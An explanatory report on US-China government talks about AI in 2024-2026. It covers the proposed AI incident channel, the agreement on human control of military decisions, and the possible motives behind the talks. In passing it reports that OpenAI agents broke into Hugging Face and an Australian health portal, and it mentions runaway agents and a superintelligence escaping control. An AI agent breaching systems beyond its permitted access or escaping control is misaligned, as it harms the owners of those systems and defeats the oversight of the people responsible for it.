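China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China used the meeting to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Chinese radio report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that the meeting made no meaningful progress. That November, however, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

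After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government said the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI. According to CBS News, the White House did not confirm this at the time. By July both sides were planning a September meeting, and China expected to spend a month deciding which officials to send, Quartz (2026) reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

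U.S. and Chinese delegations discussed AI in New York on 20 September, alongside trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with the United States, led the delegations. China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The next day Bessent said the two sides had agreed to open an "incident line" for AI emergencies, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) on 凤凰网, the website of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix.

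Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington later that week. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November.

The White House called the talks the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them the China-US AI Dialogue. Trump wanted to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to do so, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name is not evidence that the governments discussed machines far more capable than people.

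At a briefing on 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its position. The reporter pointed out that Beijing had long favoured a broad approach, with ethical rules and cooperation among many countries, while Washington preferred a narrow one limited to safety and warnings. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo answered that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum and was also willing to talk to the United States.

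### How the incident channel might work

Triolo thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Both governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the messages.

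Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the talks between Washington and Beijing to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

The channel's most obvious use is to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health portals. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington could assure Beijing that a similar break-in at a sensitive Chinese site was not deliberate.

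A phone call alone would not prove that an incident was an accident, because a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. To be believed, the caller might have to share records of what the system did and how the company responded. Those records could expose commercial or military secrets, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect them.

None of these details was public by mid-November. The White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

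In a post reprinted by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian said the governments should use the November talks to define major risk and serious loss of control, and to set deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. It quoted people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that there had been too little time in September for specifics.

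The law professor Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, that even a well-designed channel would come into use only after something had gone wrong. He says the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A warning that a superintelligence had escaped control might come too late to help anyone.

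### The Shenzhen meeting and the November talks

Bessent raised expectations in a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

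Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he said the leaders had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to other major operations. But *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, points out that China's account of the meeting mentioned only keeping AI under human control, not limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

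The Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue was due to take place on 27 November. By 4 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened, or any result from it. The meeting may have been postponed, or the officials may have met without publicity.

### What the two governments have agreed

| Subject | What they have said | What is missing |
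|---|---|---|
| The danger | Xi wants AI under human control, and Bessent speaks of shared risks | A common definition of major risk or loss of control |
| Sharing information | They will open an incident channel, hold a dialogue and perhaps compare testing methods | An opening date, a threshold for warnings and staff |
| Military use | Bessent says people must take part in major decisions | Chinese confirmation of the details, and a way to check |
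| Limits on development | Trump mentions "minimum guardrails" | Any limit on how powerful a system may be or how fast anyone may build it |

Both governments accept that AI poses some dangers to both countries and have promised to exchange information about them, but they have not agreed to slow AI development. The military understanding, if it holds, restricts how armies use AI. That could prevent an accidental war, but it would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence that nobody can contain.

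Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support, VOA reported. He said cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

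### Why they talked

The AI talks are closely tied to trade, and Beijing could want them solely for the sake of a stable relationship with Washington. The same officials who negotiate tariffs ran the first AI dialogue, and the September summit also produced a plan to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. In Shenzhen, Xi hoped that good relations with Trump would stop further chip controls, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Guo said that exchanges on AI were part of building a stable relationship, as reported in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

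China also agreed in November to hold an AI dialogue with Australia, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Australia is not competing with China to build superintelligence, so agreeing to such talks is weak evidence that a government fears a ruinous race.

Cyberattacks explain better than trade why the governments chose to discuss AI accidents. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that new American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent had warned that AI could attack American banks on a large scale. China has similar worries, since American researchers used AI in September to expose a flaw in WeChat, an app with more than 800 million Chinese users. The Hugging Face attack probably made an incident channel seem more urgent, but it cannot have started the talks, because the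 leaders had discussed AI two months earlier.

Fear of an accidental conflict explains the channel equally well. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but both kept developing new nuclear weapons for decades. Rivals can want to avoid a war neither intends while each still hopes to gain an advantage over the other.

The fear that everyone would lose an AI race may have played some part in the talks. Bessent listed uncontrollable AI agents among the topics for future talks, along with cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But the two countries can work together against terrorists, and even against runaway agents, without giving up the race. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, did argue before the September summit that everyone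 would lose, and called for a binding accord because "no nation can survive an uncontrollable superintelligence". Trump and Xi did not sign such an accord.

If that fear were the main motive, we would expect at least one government to have given up some advantage to reduce the danger. Instead, the United States tightened its chip controls, and China kept building its own chips. This isn't conclusive, because frightened governments that distrust each other might also start with a hotline. But so far the two governments have agreed only to things that each would want even if it expected to win the race.
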